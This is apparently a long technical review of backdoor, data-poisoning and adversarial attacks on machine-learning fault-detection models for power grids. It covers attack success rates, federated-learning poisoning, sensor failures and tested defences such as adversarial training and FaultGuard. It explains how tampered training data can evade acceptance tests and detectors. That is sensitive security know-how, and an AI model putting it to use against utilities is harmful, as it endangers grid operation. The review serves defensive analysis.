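With a backdoor, even a clean test set may reveal nothing. Researchers therefore report two numbers:

clean accuracy = share of ordinary inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *y*

attack success rate = share of marked inputs *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) = *t*

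Here *f* is the model, *y* is the correct label, *x′* is an input that contains the attacker's pattern, and *t* is the label the attacker wants. An acceptance test measures only clean accuracy. The utility can't calculate the attack success rate because it doesn't know the pattern and its test data won't contain it.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that large neural networks have room to memorise odd examples without getting much worse at the rest, so a model can score highly on both.

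### Sending the crew to the wrong line

Bai, Wang and Li (2022) believed their paper, *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, was the first study of backdoors in power systems. They simulated faults on a 68-bus test network and collected 1,642 samples, each labelled with one of 86 fault locations or as normal. They trained on 80% of the samples and tested on the rest. The models were two neural networks and a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap.

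The attacker wanted every marked input to get the same label, a fault at location 1. When the attacker tampered with 10% of the training data, all three models gave that label to more than 98% of marked inputs on average. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.04% for the simpler neural network, 1.81% for the other neural network and 9.31% for the support vector machine.

The test set had about 328 samples, so each sample accounted for about 0.3% of the accuracy score. The simpler network's accuracy fell by much less than that, and no utility could have noticed the change. A 9% drop is easier to notice, but only for a utility that has a clean version of the model for comparison.

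This attack makes the model report the wrong fault location. Bai and colleagues point out that the attacker could choose "normal" as the label instead, so that the model misses the fault, but they don't report results for that.

The data altered by Bai and colleagues also obeyed the laws of electricity. Voltages, currents and power flows remained consistent with one another, and the values stayed within the limits of the equipment. A control room's consistency checks would do little to remove such data from a training set. But Bai and colleagues designed the data to be consistent and don't report testing it against a working detector, so the undetectability they claim is a design goal rather than a reported result.

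A much simpler check, counting the labels, might have exposed the attack. The attacker relabelled about 131 samples, ten per cent of the training data, as location 1. If the samples were originally spread evenly, each label would have had about 15 training examples, so the attack would have made location 1 roughly ten times as common as any other line.

### Reporting faults as normal

The newer study, *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026), did try to make the detector miss faults. In its simulated 123-bus feeder, the faults were voltages above or below the safe range, not short circuits. The detector compared each snapshot of the feeder with written descriptions of possible conditions and chose the closest match.

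The backdoor lowered the detector's accuracy on clean data from 0.87 to 0.84 and its recall from 0.88 to 0.84. When fault data contained the attacker's pattern, the backdoored model tended to report no fault. The attack worked when the attacker had tampered with 10% of the training data, and it became more effective as that share grew.

Jean and Kuniyilh call the loss of accuracy minimal, but the error rate rose from 13% to 16%, which is about 23% more errors. Still, a buyer would see only the finished model, and might take one with an accuracy of 0.84 for a mediocre detector on a difficult feeder. It is harder to judge how well the attack worked, because the paper reports low F1 scores on marked data but no success rate to compare with the 98% from the 2022 study.

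### How much access the attackers needed

| | 68-bus study (2022) | 123-bus study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training readings | Attacker alters some, either directly or by falsifying measurements | Attacker alters some |
| Training labels | Attacker changes them | Attacker leaves them as they are |
| Knowledge | The grid's electrical layout | Part of the model's design |
| Role in training | None | Takes part, or at least gets feedback on the model's errors |
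| Readings once the model is in use | Attacker alters them | Attacker alters them through compromised devices |
| Result | Fault reported on the wrong line | Fault reported as normal |

The attacker in the 2022 study didn't need to know the model, since the same approach worked on three different ones. The hardest part was changing the labels. A false reading can enter through a sensor or a gateway, but the fault records usually sit in another system, so this attacker needs write access to both. Bai and colleagues also considered an attacker who could change only measurements and labels, but they don't report separate results for that case.

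The 2026 attacker needed still more access, because few outsiders can take part in training. An employee of the supplier could, and so could an intruder with long-term access to the supplier's systems. That attacker would also need a way into the utility's devices, perhaps months later, when a real fault occurred.

An attacker who can alter live readings during a fault could replace them with normal ones, without needing a backdoor. A backdoor might require a smaller change to the live data, and it should work more reliably than an improvised forgery. Those advantages seem modest for an intruder who already controls a substation, and more useful to somebody with easy access to training and only a brief chance to alter the live data.

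### When sites train a model together

Wind farms and solar parks could make up for the shortage of fault examples by pooling their records, but owners often refuse. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Fault Diagnosis for Multiple Wind Farms*, attribute the reluctance to commercial competition and worries about privacy. Federated learning is the usual answer. A central server sends the same model to every site, each site trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new shared model and sends that out again. In the simplest version, the server takes an average:

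*w*(shared) = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the model weights from *n* sites. The raw data never leave the sites.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied federated learning to fault diagnosis in solar plants in *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Fault Diagnosis of PV Stations*. Most federated studies of individual wind turbines have dealt with condition monitoring and anomaly detection, according to *A Behaviour-Aware Federated Forecasting Framework for Distributed Stand-Alone Wind Turbines* (2026). Much of this work is still research, and *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (2024), a survey of uses and weaknesses, discusses a gap between the published methods and what grids use in practice.

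CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place gives attackers a valuable target, and the NSA recommends federated learning as a way to limit data sharing. The official guidance doesn't explicitly state the trade-off, which is that the server receives only model weights and can't screen the raw data. One dishonest or compromised site can influence the model that every other site uses.

Under the averaging formula, a tampered site contributes half of the average in a group of two but only a fifth in a group of five. In *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Zhang and Sikdar (2025) simulated ten sites that jointly trained a power-quality classifier. They found that one compromised site failed to plant a chosen error, but two or more could succeed, even when the server discarded suspicious contributions. Compromising two of the ten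 sites would be harder if each had a different owner than if the same contractor maintained several of them.

The most detailed test of defences concerns forecasts of household electricity, not faults. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) used smart-meter records from 20 Australian homes in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*. They put the homes in groups of two and tampered with one home's training data in each group, which is a harsh test. In the worst case, the other homes' forecasts of solar output had 131% more error. An attack aimed at certain hours of the day raised the error in those hours by up to 48%. Sievers and colleagues call this second attack a backdoor, although the attacker didn't need to alter any home's later readings.

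The table shows the change in the untampered homes' forecast error compared with an unattacked shared model. The backdoor columns cover only the targeted hours.

| Defence | Solar output, general poisoning | Solar output, backdoor | Electricity demand, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +131% | +45% | +10% |
| Groups of five instead of two | +35% | +14% | −4% |
| Giving less weight to sites whose models test badly | +2% | +10% | +13% |
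| Each home retrains the shared model on its own data | −2% | −0.4% | −4% |
| All three | +1% | +1% | −12% |

(The 45% comes from a separate set of results in the same paper, which is why it differs slightly from the 48%.)

Weighting sites by test results nearly cancelled the effect of the general poisoning but helped much less against the backdoor, probably because a model with a narrow flaw can still do well on an ordinary test. For electricity demand, it did slightly worse against the backdoor than no defence. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) had better results with a similar idea. Its models detect cyberattacks on small local grids, and the server gives less weight to sites that raise too many false alarms. When some sites sent poisoned updates, plain averaging failed badly but the weighted version kept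 working. The published account doesn't describe a backdoor, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Local retraining may not suit fault detection, even though it seems to be the best of the defences. A home has years of half-hourly readings, and each forecast can be checked against the actual value half an hour later. A wind farm joins a shared scheme precisely because it has seen few gearbox failures, or none, so it has little or no failure data to retrain on. Retraining also made some forecasts better than those of the unattacked shared model, by 11% for demand in the poisoning tests, so it is unclear how much these homes gained from sharing at all. The tables that compare the defences don't include a model trained only on a home's own data, which would have helped to settle this.

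### Tracing and screening the data

Official advice on poisoning starts with knowing where the data came from. The NSA recommends a tamper-evident log of every change to the data, with a digital signature from the person who made it. Software should check the database before every training run, and if the check fails, staff should stop the training and audit the data. For a maintenance model, a technician would sign each fault label and any later correction to it.

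Signed records would make the 2022 attack much harder, because it depended on changing labels, but would help less against the 2026 attack, which left the labels alone. A signature proves only that a reading hasn't changed since it was signed. If an intruder falsifies the reading at the sensor or the gateway, the system will sign and store a false value.

Screening tries to catch bad data whatever their origin. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes methods that look for outliers, such as examples that lie far from the rest or have an unusual effect on the model during training. The NSA advises screening before every retraining. However, real faults are outliers too. In the Irish turbine records, faults made up only 1.1% of the total, so a filter that deleted the most unusual 1% could remove many of the examples most needed for training. An engineer should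 probably review flagged examples before anyone deletes them.

Two of the NSA's other suggestions also need care with fault models. The first is to outnumber the poisoned examples by adding clean data, including artificial variations of existing examples. Researchers often create artificial fault records because real ones are scarce, but variations of tampered records will multiply the damage, so the originals have to be screened first. The second is to combine several different models, in the hope that poisoning affects only some of them. In the 2022 study, the tampering defeated all three kinds of model, so a vote among them would have produced the result the attacker wanted. The models would need separate training data, which few utilities have.

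The NSA also offers a rule of thumb that slow changes in performance suggest ordinary drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. This could catch crude poisoning, but it is weak protection on a grid. A replaced sensor or a new solar plant can change the readings abruptly without any attack, and an attacker with months of access can poison the data slowly. The rule would also miss a successful backdoor, which causes almost no change in ordinary performance.

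When a utility buys data or models, it depends largely on the supplier's assurances. The NSA suggests asking for a formal certificate that the training data contain no known compromised material, though this would not rule out undetected compromises. CISA suggests contracts that require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains and where its models are hosted, and to warn customers if they find signs that a model can give improper advice. CISA also wants operators to be able to switch AI features off.

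There is very little evidence that these defences protect a fault-detection model. Neither backdoor study tested a defence, and the tests on energy data covered forecasting and attack detection, not fault detection. Jean and Kuniyilh plan to try several defences in later work, including training methods that resist tampering and software that looks for the attacker's pattern.

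## How realistic are the attacks tested in the laboratory?

Most laboratory attacks are probably harsher than anything a utility will face soon, mainly because the simulated attackers know too much and can alter too much. But some of the same kinds of model also fail without an attacker, when a sensor breaks or when a utility installs them at a different substation.

### Small datasets and flattering tests

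Nearly all the attack studies on grid faults used simulated data, and several had fewer than 4,000 examples. On such data, a model's score before the attack can be too high, which makes the drop in score look larger than it would be in service.

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, measured how the train-test split affects the scores of models that detect cyberattacks, not faults. They had 1,529 half-second recordings of normal operation and five kinds of attack. When they shuffled the recordings before splitting them into training and test sets, a random forest had an F1 score of 0.96, averaged over the classes. Neighbouring recordings are almost identical, so many test recordings had a near-copy in the training set. When they trained only on earlier recordings and tested on later ones, the score fell to 0.88 on average and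 to 0.80 in their strictest single split. Four other kinds of model also scored lower. The one that drew most on earlier recordings had the best shuffled score, 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87.

Even the lower scores may overstate how well the models recognise attacks. Each kind of attack came from its own recording session, so a model could have learned to recognise the session instead.

These problems make the size of an attack's effect uncertain, but they can't account for all of it. In a made-up example, shuffled data might turn a true accuracy of 60% into a measured 71%, but it wouldn't cause the further drop to 16% that the Bari researchers saw when they attacked their fault-zone model.

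### Readings that no grid could produce

Hoque and colleagues describe attacks on computed features, such as the summary numbers altered in the Bari study, as stress bounds. These attacks do at least as much damage as any real attack within the same limits, but they may be impossible to carry out.

*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) tested on simulated grids how much it matters whether altered measurements obey the laws of power flow. The standard control-room check for inconsistent measurements flagged every altered record that broke those laws, but it flagged altered records that obeyed them no more often than unaltered ones. Obeying the laws also put the attacker at a disadvantage. When the attacker designed small changes on a stand-in model, the changes that obeyed the laws kept only a fifth to a third of their effect on other models.

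Physical limits weakened the attack much less when the attacker knew the model. Hoque and colleagues simulated a 14-bus grid and allowed only changes that corresponded to a possible state of the grid, but the detector's score still fell from 0.97 to 0.33. A model that always gives the same answer would also score 0.33 on evenly split data with two labels. However, the simulation used a simplified linear version of the power-flow equations, and changes designed for that version don't generally pass checks based on the full equations that real control rooms use.

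Attackers also face limits that tests of the classifier alone leave out. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, an alteration that fools the model is of little use if it also cancels the physical effect the attacker wanted. The older review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* adds that an attacker who can't alter some of the sensors may fail altogether, because power quantities are closely linked.

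### Would an intruder bother?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations don't need models hardened against attack. An attacker with complete knowledge of a model, they write, "probably has easier ways to effect negative outcomes". In their example, altering a medical scan so that a model misses a cancer takes far more effort than altering the patient's record. The equivalent at a utility would be an intruder falsifying months of transformer readings when the same access would let them mark the inspection as done.

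Studying other industries, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. The gradients in the title are the calculations that white-box attacks use to find the most damaging change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats their finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using such calculations to evade detection.

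Raff and colleagues also put the argument into numbers. Let *A* be a model's accuracy, *p* the share of its predictions that are under attack and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening it. Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, every attack on the hardened one fails, and all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of extra training, hardening is then worthwhile only if

*z* < *A* × *p*

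If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions are under attack, hardening it is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. A fault-detection model would be attacked far less often. If one check in 100,000 were falsified, the limit would be about 0.001 points, and almost every defence lowers accuracy by more than that.

But errors don't all cost the same. If a fault hidden by an attacker costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the limit becomes

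*z* < *k p A* ÷ (1 − *p* + *k p*)

and with *k* = 1,000 it rises to about 0.94 points, nearly the same as in the first example. The sceptical conclusion therefore depends on how often attackers will try and what a hidden fault costs, and there are no good figures for either in the power industry.

The laboratory attacks also deserve to be taken seriously because models and their data do leak. Raff and colleagues accept that hardening a model makes sense after a data theft, or when customers receive the model and can take it apart. They cite a facial-recognition company that exposed its training data and code to anyone through a misconfigured web service. Utilities are moving towards both situations, with models inside meters on the sides of buildings and pooled data in manufacturers' clouds. An intruder may not need the model, since false readings designed on a stand-in network did almost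 as much damage to the jet-engine forecasts as those designed on the forecasting model itself.

The medical-record argument assumes that the attacker cares only about the result. Some attackers may also want to avoid suspicion, and a model's failure to forecast a fault looks more accidental than a forged inspection record.

Finally, testing the worst case can be useful even if nobody ever attacks. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), an early study of learned grid control, suggests treating the attacker as the worst possible measurement noise and testing for it before deployment. Such a test doesn't show how likely the worst case is, so an engineer who treats every white-box result as a forecast will spend money in the wrong places.

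If real intruders use simple tactics, as the sceptics' evidence suggests, the studies that deserve the most attention are those in which the attacker knew nothing about the model, because they are the most realistic. In one such study, inflating a turbine's wind speeds by a fixed rule hurt one model badly but barely affected another.

### When sensors fail on their own

In a December 2025 study, Oelhaf and colleagues measured the effect of missing and degraded data caused by ordinary equipment trouble. They used the group's 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV double line. A small neural network took 50-millisecond windows of the 48 voltage and current signals as input. One version classified each window as "no fault" or one of ten types of short circuit, and another estimated the fault's position along the line. The researchers kept all the windows from each simulated fault in either the training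 set or the test set, which avoided the near-copies that shuffling would have put in both.

| Missing data | Fault-type score (F1) | Average location error, % of line length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 7.8 |
| All voltages | about 0.99 | 13.4 |
| All currents | about 0.99 | 20.6 |
| One of the three phases | 0.85–0.87 | about 9.8 |
| One whole substation | about 0.99 | 9.2–15.9 |
| Gaps of up to 20 milliseconds | 0.986–0.990 | 7.5–7.7 |
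| 100 samples a second instead of 6,400 | 0.894 | 14.7 |

Fault location is affected most. On a 100 km line, losing the current measurements would raise the average error from about 8 km to about 21 km, so a crew could spend hours searching the wrong stretch. The fault-type model withstood the loss of all current measurements but not the loss of a single phase, probably because it identifies a fault by comparing the phases.

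The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers retrained the network for each kind of missing data. They probably did for the lower sampling rates, because those shrink the network's input. If they retrained it every time, the table shows how much information the remaining sensors carry. A model trained on all the sensors might do considerably worse if one failed in service.

The attack studies used other models and grids, so their figures can't be compared with these. The quantum benchmark tested both deliberate changes and random noise on the same models, though those models detected attacks, not faults. Small deliberate changes reduced every model that had been nearly perfect to a score between 0.28 and 0.33, while random noise of the same size left scores between 0.35 and 0.91. Larger random noise lowered all the nonlinear models to 0.33, because they began to report normal records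 as attacks. A noisy sensor can therefore do as much harm as an attacker, but only with a larger disturbance.

### A model moved to another relay

Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues tested how well a model trained at one relay works at another (*Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, October 2026). Their simulated 110 kV network had three substations in a row and eight relays. They trained a small neural network on the voltages and currents from one relay, chose its threshold there, and then ran it unchanged at all eight. They repeated this for every relay, which gave 64 combinations, and trained each model five times from different random starting points. All the tests used the same 701 simulations, none of which were used in training.

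| Trained at → used at | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| The same relay | 8.8% | 39.9% |
| Another relay at the same substation | 9.6% | 38.5% |
| One outer substation → the other | 13.2% | 40.5% |
| Outer substation → middle one | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| Middle substation → outer one | 67.0% | 16.6% |

Across all the moves, the false-alarm rate rose from 8.8% to 34.1%, and in the worst pairing it averaged 91%. The F1 score hardly changed, from 0.730 to 0.734, partly because the moved models missed fewer faults. The other reason is that about two-thirds of the test windows contained a fault, far more than on a real line, which left relatively few normal windows that could trigger false alarms.

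The model already performed poorly at its own relay, missing about 40% of fault windows. Its task was hard because it had to recognise a fault anywhere in the network from one relay's measurements, and the researchers warn against applying the size of the effect to other models. The direction of the effect is still worrying for manufacturers who want to sell one model to many sites. A utility that installed such a model could see its false alarms quadruple and reasonably suspect an attack.

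### An attack or a bad sensor?

Operators need to tell faults from attacks because a technician can deal with a broken sensor, but an attack requires a security team, which may need to disconnect the site. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*, warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often recover in the wrong way and leave the system more vulnerable. They also explain that measurements alone seldom distinguish the two, because real signals are noisy and there are few recorded attacks or failures from which a model could learn the difference. Some faults also go undetected, such as a short circuit in a solar array in weak sunlight, when the current is too small to melt the fuse.

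Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, simulated four wells with 15 instruments and compared the readings with a physical model of pressures, flows and temperatures. A classifier then attributed each deviation to a worn instrument, the weather or an attack. The system detected all the attacks, half of them within 1.7 hours, but identified only 42% as attacks when the alarm went off and 73% six hours later. It always recognised a stuck sensor, but a slowly drifting one only about half the time. When an attacker instead kept the readings physically consistent with one another, the system detected 45% of the attacks and almost never identified them as attacks.

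Some of the confusion between single-sensor faults and single-sensor attacks arose because the researchers gave them similar shapes. This is a fair test, since a competent intruder would try to imitate a worn sensor. Like the relay models, the system also failed when moved unchanged to a new simulated site, where its average F1 score was 0.15. Refitting its physical model to 60 normal recordings from that site brought the score back to 0.83. A utility could refit any model that compares readings with physical expectations in the same way, without waiting for faults to happen.

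Network traffic can help distinguish some attacks from faults. Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, tested methods of doing so on two public datasets. On the first, from a digital substation, their best method averaged an F1 score of 0.93, and network traffic alone gave 0.87. On the second, where the false data are designed to imitate real faults, no method scored above 0.45. They had also held back entire recording files for testing, and they don't know how much of the low score is due to that.

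Hoque and colleagues found a similar divide in real traffic from a protocol used to control substations. Using traffic data, they detected 87% to 98% of the attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside the messages. Falsified readings that reach a fault model usually come from attacks that change the values.

Analysts therefore combine logs and measurements by hand, which is slow. Ahsan and colleagues automated part of this work by tracing a suspicious reading through the control software and comparing its path with logged events. They tested the method on five case studies, including one designed to find out when it identifies the wrong cause. The results show that the method can work, but five cases are far too few to estimate its error rate.

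### Interference with the machine itself

An attacker can also change what the sensor measures instead of altering the data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities* (Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos et al., 2025) tested this on one of ten large fans in a Greek textile-fibre factory. Working with the plant's production and maintenance staff, the researchers made five kinds of small, reversible mechanical change to the fan or its vibration sensor during planned production stops. Four neural networks, already trained to recognise normal running and three types of fault, then classified the recordings.

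The errors were systematic. For the most robust network, an average of 67% of the recordings from each change received the same label. One change was mostly labelled as normal, and others were labelled as specific faults. But some of the changes were real, mild mechanical defects, so a network that labelled them as faults wasn't clearly wrong. The researchers chose them to imitate common maintenance mistakes, and such mistakes may well be a more likely cause than sabotage.

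The readings in these tests were accurate measurements of an altered machine. They were consistent with the laws of physics, and a digital signature or an encrypted link would not have stopped the attacks. However, the attacker has to stand next to the machine and can reach only one at a time.

Retraining the final stage of the best network on labelled examples of the interference raised accuracy to 96.5% on a mixture of real faults and altered conditions. However, the examples came from the same five changes on the same fan, so it is unclear whether the model would recognise a change it wasn't trained on.

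### A test that would be convincing

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is one part of a longer chain. In a convincing trial, the utility or an independent laboratory would test the whole chain on its own equipment. In their scoping review, Oelhaf and colleagues recommend feeding real fault recordings into a hardware test bench, because a bench driven by a simulated grid leaves out whatever the simulation leaves out. Real relays, gateways and software would process the signals, with realistic delays and lost messages.

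In a realistic test, the testers would alter the measurements before the software processes them, so that false readings have to get past the same filters, consistency checks and neighbouring relays as in a substation. They would start with an attacker who knows nothing about the system, end with one who knows everything about it, and report each result separately. They would train the model on older recordings, fix its threshold, and then test it on newer recordings, including some from relays not used in training.

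Laboratory trials of attacks should also include ordinary problems, such as dead sensors, noise, a missing phase and maintenance mistakes, in random order and unannounced. Testers can then measure how much worse an attack is than these ordinary problems and see whether the staff on duty can tell the two apart. Along with missed faults and false alarms, the results should include the effects on the utility's operations, such as the breakers it would have opened and the hours a crew would have lost.

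The main obstacle to testing attacks on working machines is the disruption to production. The fan study had to fit each change into a planned eight-hour stop, and it didn't repeat its experiments because that would have disrupted production too much. A test bench can repeat an attack hundreds of times without stopping production, so a utility could do most of its testing there and save its few planned stops for checking that the real machine behaves like the bench.

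## Which defences for the models have been tested, and how well do they hold?

Adversarial training is the best-supported defence for fault models. On a simulated chemical plant, it kept three neural networks at 71% accuracy or better under all six attacks tried, but one network's accuracy on untampered data fell from 90% to 77%. Researchers have also put anomaly detectors in front of fault models, cleaned the inputs, added noise to the training data and built physical laws into the models. These defences mostly work against the attacks they were designed to stop, but several failed against a different attack. Very few studies have tested an attacker who knows about the defence.

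### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training adds an opponent to the ordinary training process. Before each adjustment of the weights, the algorithm looks for the small change to the readings that would make the current model most wrong. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer on the changed readings anyway. In symbols, it looks for the weights *θ* that solve

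min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a set of readings, *y* is its correct label and *δ* is a change no larger than the limit *ε*. The function *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over the training examples. The attacker chooses *δ* to make the error as large as possible (the inner maximum), and the defender trains the model to make the average of these worst-case errors as small as possible (the outer minimum).

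Suppose *x* is a recording of one phase touching the ground. The inner step might find a change that makes the model report two phases touching each other. The outer step trains the model on the changed recording with its true label, which shifts the weights slightly. The old change may no longer work, so the algorithm looks for a new one and repeats both steps thousands of times.

Finding the exact worst change to an input takes far too long for a large network, so adversarial training uses an attack method that finds a fairly bad one. The model learns to resist that method and perhaps closely related ones. *Defending against frequency based attacks with diffusion models* (2025) describes adversarial training as typically tailored to the attack types it used. In an early industrial example, *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt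 and Ge, 2022) presents an attack that alters a single variable and a form of adversarial training to match. The training defended well against that attack on data from a simulated chemical plant and from steel plates, but these results are little evidence of how well it would defend against attacks that alter many variables.

### FaultGuard on the 13-bus feeder

*FaultGuard* (Efatinasab, Marchiori and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete attempt to defend a model that identifies grid faults. It uses the Bari group's simulated short circuits on the 13-bus feeder. An anomaly detector first discards suspicious readings. The rest go to two small recurrent networks, one for the fault's type and one for its zone, both hardened by adversarial training.

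Without an attack, the networks scored 0.958 on the zone and 0.604 on the type. The researchers also rebuilt the Bari group's network, which scored 0.800 and 0.407 on the same tasks. They attacked their own networks with five white-box methods at several strengths. The table covers the weakest strength.

| Network | Untampered readings | Under the five attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone, ordinary training | 0.958 | 0.381–0.701 | 1.3 minutes |
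| Zone, adversarial training | 0.965 | 0.930–0.951 | 95 minutes |
| Type, ordinary training | 0.604 | 0.125–0.208 | 1.2 minutes |
| Type, adversarial training | 0.618 | 0.444–0.500 | 79 minutes |

The zone network recovered almost completely. The hardened type network was still wrong at least half the time under the weakest attacks, though it was already wrong on four faults in ten without an attack. The paper shows results for stronger attacks, up to ten times as large, only in graphs.

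These scores seem to come from very few test cases. All 24 accuracy figures behind the table are multiples of 1/144, truncated to three decimals, so each probably comes from 144 answers. If so, the hardened zone network's gain on untampered readings, from 0.958 to 0.965, is one more correct answer.

The test cases may also be too easy. Each is a window of consecutive records that overlaps its neighbour by half. Efatinasab and colleagues describe cutting the windows before they describe splitting the data. If they worked in that order, many test windows share records with training windows. They give the window length as 16 seconds, which can't be right because the simulations lasted 22 milliseconds. They may have meant 16 records, in which case a window could contain 16 separate simulated faults in the order of the data file. A relay would never receive such an input.

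Adversarial training took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, about 70 times as long as ordinary training. Efatinasab and colleagues consider this acceptable because a utility would do it only once, at installation. But in a later paper, *ProDER* (2025), Efatinasab, Susto and colleagues point out that grids gain new zones and new kinds of fault, so a fault model has to keep learning. A utility would presumably have to repeat the adversarial training at each update. An hour and a half is manageable for a monthly update, but the 13-bus dataset is tiny and a real network would need far more data.

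### The detector's blind spot

FaultGuard's detector is one of two networks trained against each other. The other network generates imitation readings, and the detector learns to tell them from genuine ones. The researchers also trained the detector on altered readings from two of the five attack methods.

Without this extra training, the detector's accuracy on the five attacks ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. The training raised it to 0.999 or 1.000 on four of the five, for both tasks. On the fifth, which searches for the smallest change that will cause an error, accuracy was 0.897 when the target was the type network. When the target was the zone network, accuracy fell from 0.232 without the extra training to 0.108 with it.

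Efatinasab and colleagues first blame the absence of this attack from the training, but they later report that including it didn't improve the detector, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the smallest possible changes leave readings too close to genuine ones for this kind of detector to separate them.

A score of 1.000 on one attack means that the detector accepted every genuine reading in that test. Whether it accepts a genuine reading doesn't depend on which attack produced the altered ones. If the test that scored 0.108 used the same detector and the same genuine readings, the detector accepted all of them there too, so they made up at most about a tenth of the data. The near-perfect scores would then mostly measure how many altered readings the detector caught, and would give very little evidence of how many genuine faults it would discard.

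FaultGuard discards the readings it flags, so a genuine fault that looks odd gets no diagnosis. If an attacker falsifies one reading in 100,000 and the detector wrongly flags one genuine reading in 100, the utility would discard about 1,000 genuine readings for every falsified one.

The researchers argue that the hardened networks protect against attacks the detector misses. The zone network kept an accuracy of 0.951 under the attack that the detector missed. This supports having two layers, but the type network's accuracy was only 0.458 under the same attack.

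### Nine types out of eleven, and a second reading

Two other claims in the FaultGuard paper are weaker than they look. The first concerns a grey-box attacker who has the grid's data but not the model. This attacker trains a network to imitate the grid's readings and feeds about 1,500 batches of the imitations to the fault networks. The paper reports an "attack success rate" of 0.818 for fault type and 0.750 for zone.

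These figures are 9 ÷ 11 and 3 ÷ 4, the share of possible labels that the network gave at least once. They don't measure how often the attack succeeded. An imitation reading made from random numbers has no true fault type for the network to get wrong. By this measure, ordinary recordings that covered all 11 fault types would be a completely successful attack. The paper therefore has no grey-box evidence for its conclusion that fault models are vulnerable whatever the attacker knows, although studies of other models do support that conclusion.

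The second claim is that waiting for another reading raises the accuracy on fault type from 0.604 to 0.843. With *a* as the accuracy on one reading and *n* as the number of readings, the paper calculates

combined accuracy = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

For two readings, the formula gives 1 − 0.396² = 0.843, the chance that at least one of the two answers is right. An operator who receives two different answers doesn't know which one is right. The paper puts the chance of a false alarm at 13.7%, but 1 − 0.843 is 15.7%.

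A more useful rule would be to act only when the two answers agree. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the ten wrong types, an agreed answer would be right about 96% of the time. The two answers would agree for only 38% of faults, but that might still be enough for some purposes.

The bigger problem is that the errors on the two readings are not independent. Readings taken moments apart record the same fault through the same sensors, so a network that gets the first one wrong will often get the second wrong too. An attacker would link the errors on purpose, because an intruder who can alter one reading can usually alter the next. Waiting for a second reading does not help if the attacker fools the network on both readings or on neither.

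### Six attacks on a simulated chemical plant

The broadest comparison of defences concerns a chemical plant, but the task is close to fault detection in a power station. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation with 52 sensor values and 28 kinds of fault. The networks scored between 0.89 and 0.91 on untampered data, and the team tried six attacks on each.

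The attacks were random noise, four white-box methods and one black-box method, in which the attacker had only the model's inputs and outputs. The black-box attacker used this data to train a substitute network, then designed the input changes using that network. Without a defence, this attack degraded the model almost as much as a white-box attack of the same type, as in the jet-engine studies.

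Besides adversarial training, the researchers tried:

- an autoencoder that rebuilds the readings before the network receives them;
- rounding each reading to one of a fixed number of levels, so that small changes disappear;
- a penalty during training on networks whose answers change sharply with small changes in the input;
- distillation, in which a second network learns to copy the first one's probabilities after the researchers have smoothed them.

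They also combined adversarial training with rounding. The table shows one of the three networks at the greatest attack strength. The last column matters most because an attacker can choose the method.

| Defence | No attack | Attack it withstood best | Attack it withstood worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
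| Rounding | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Sensitivity penalty | about 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | about 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training and rounding | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

(The two approximate figures are scores under very slight random noise, because the paper gives no exact ones for untampered data.)

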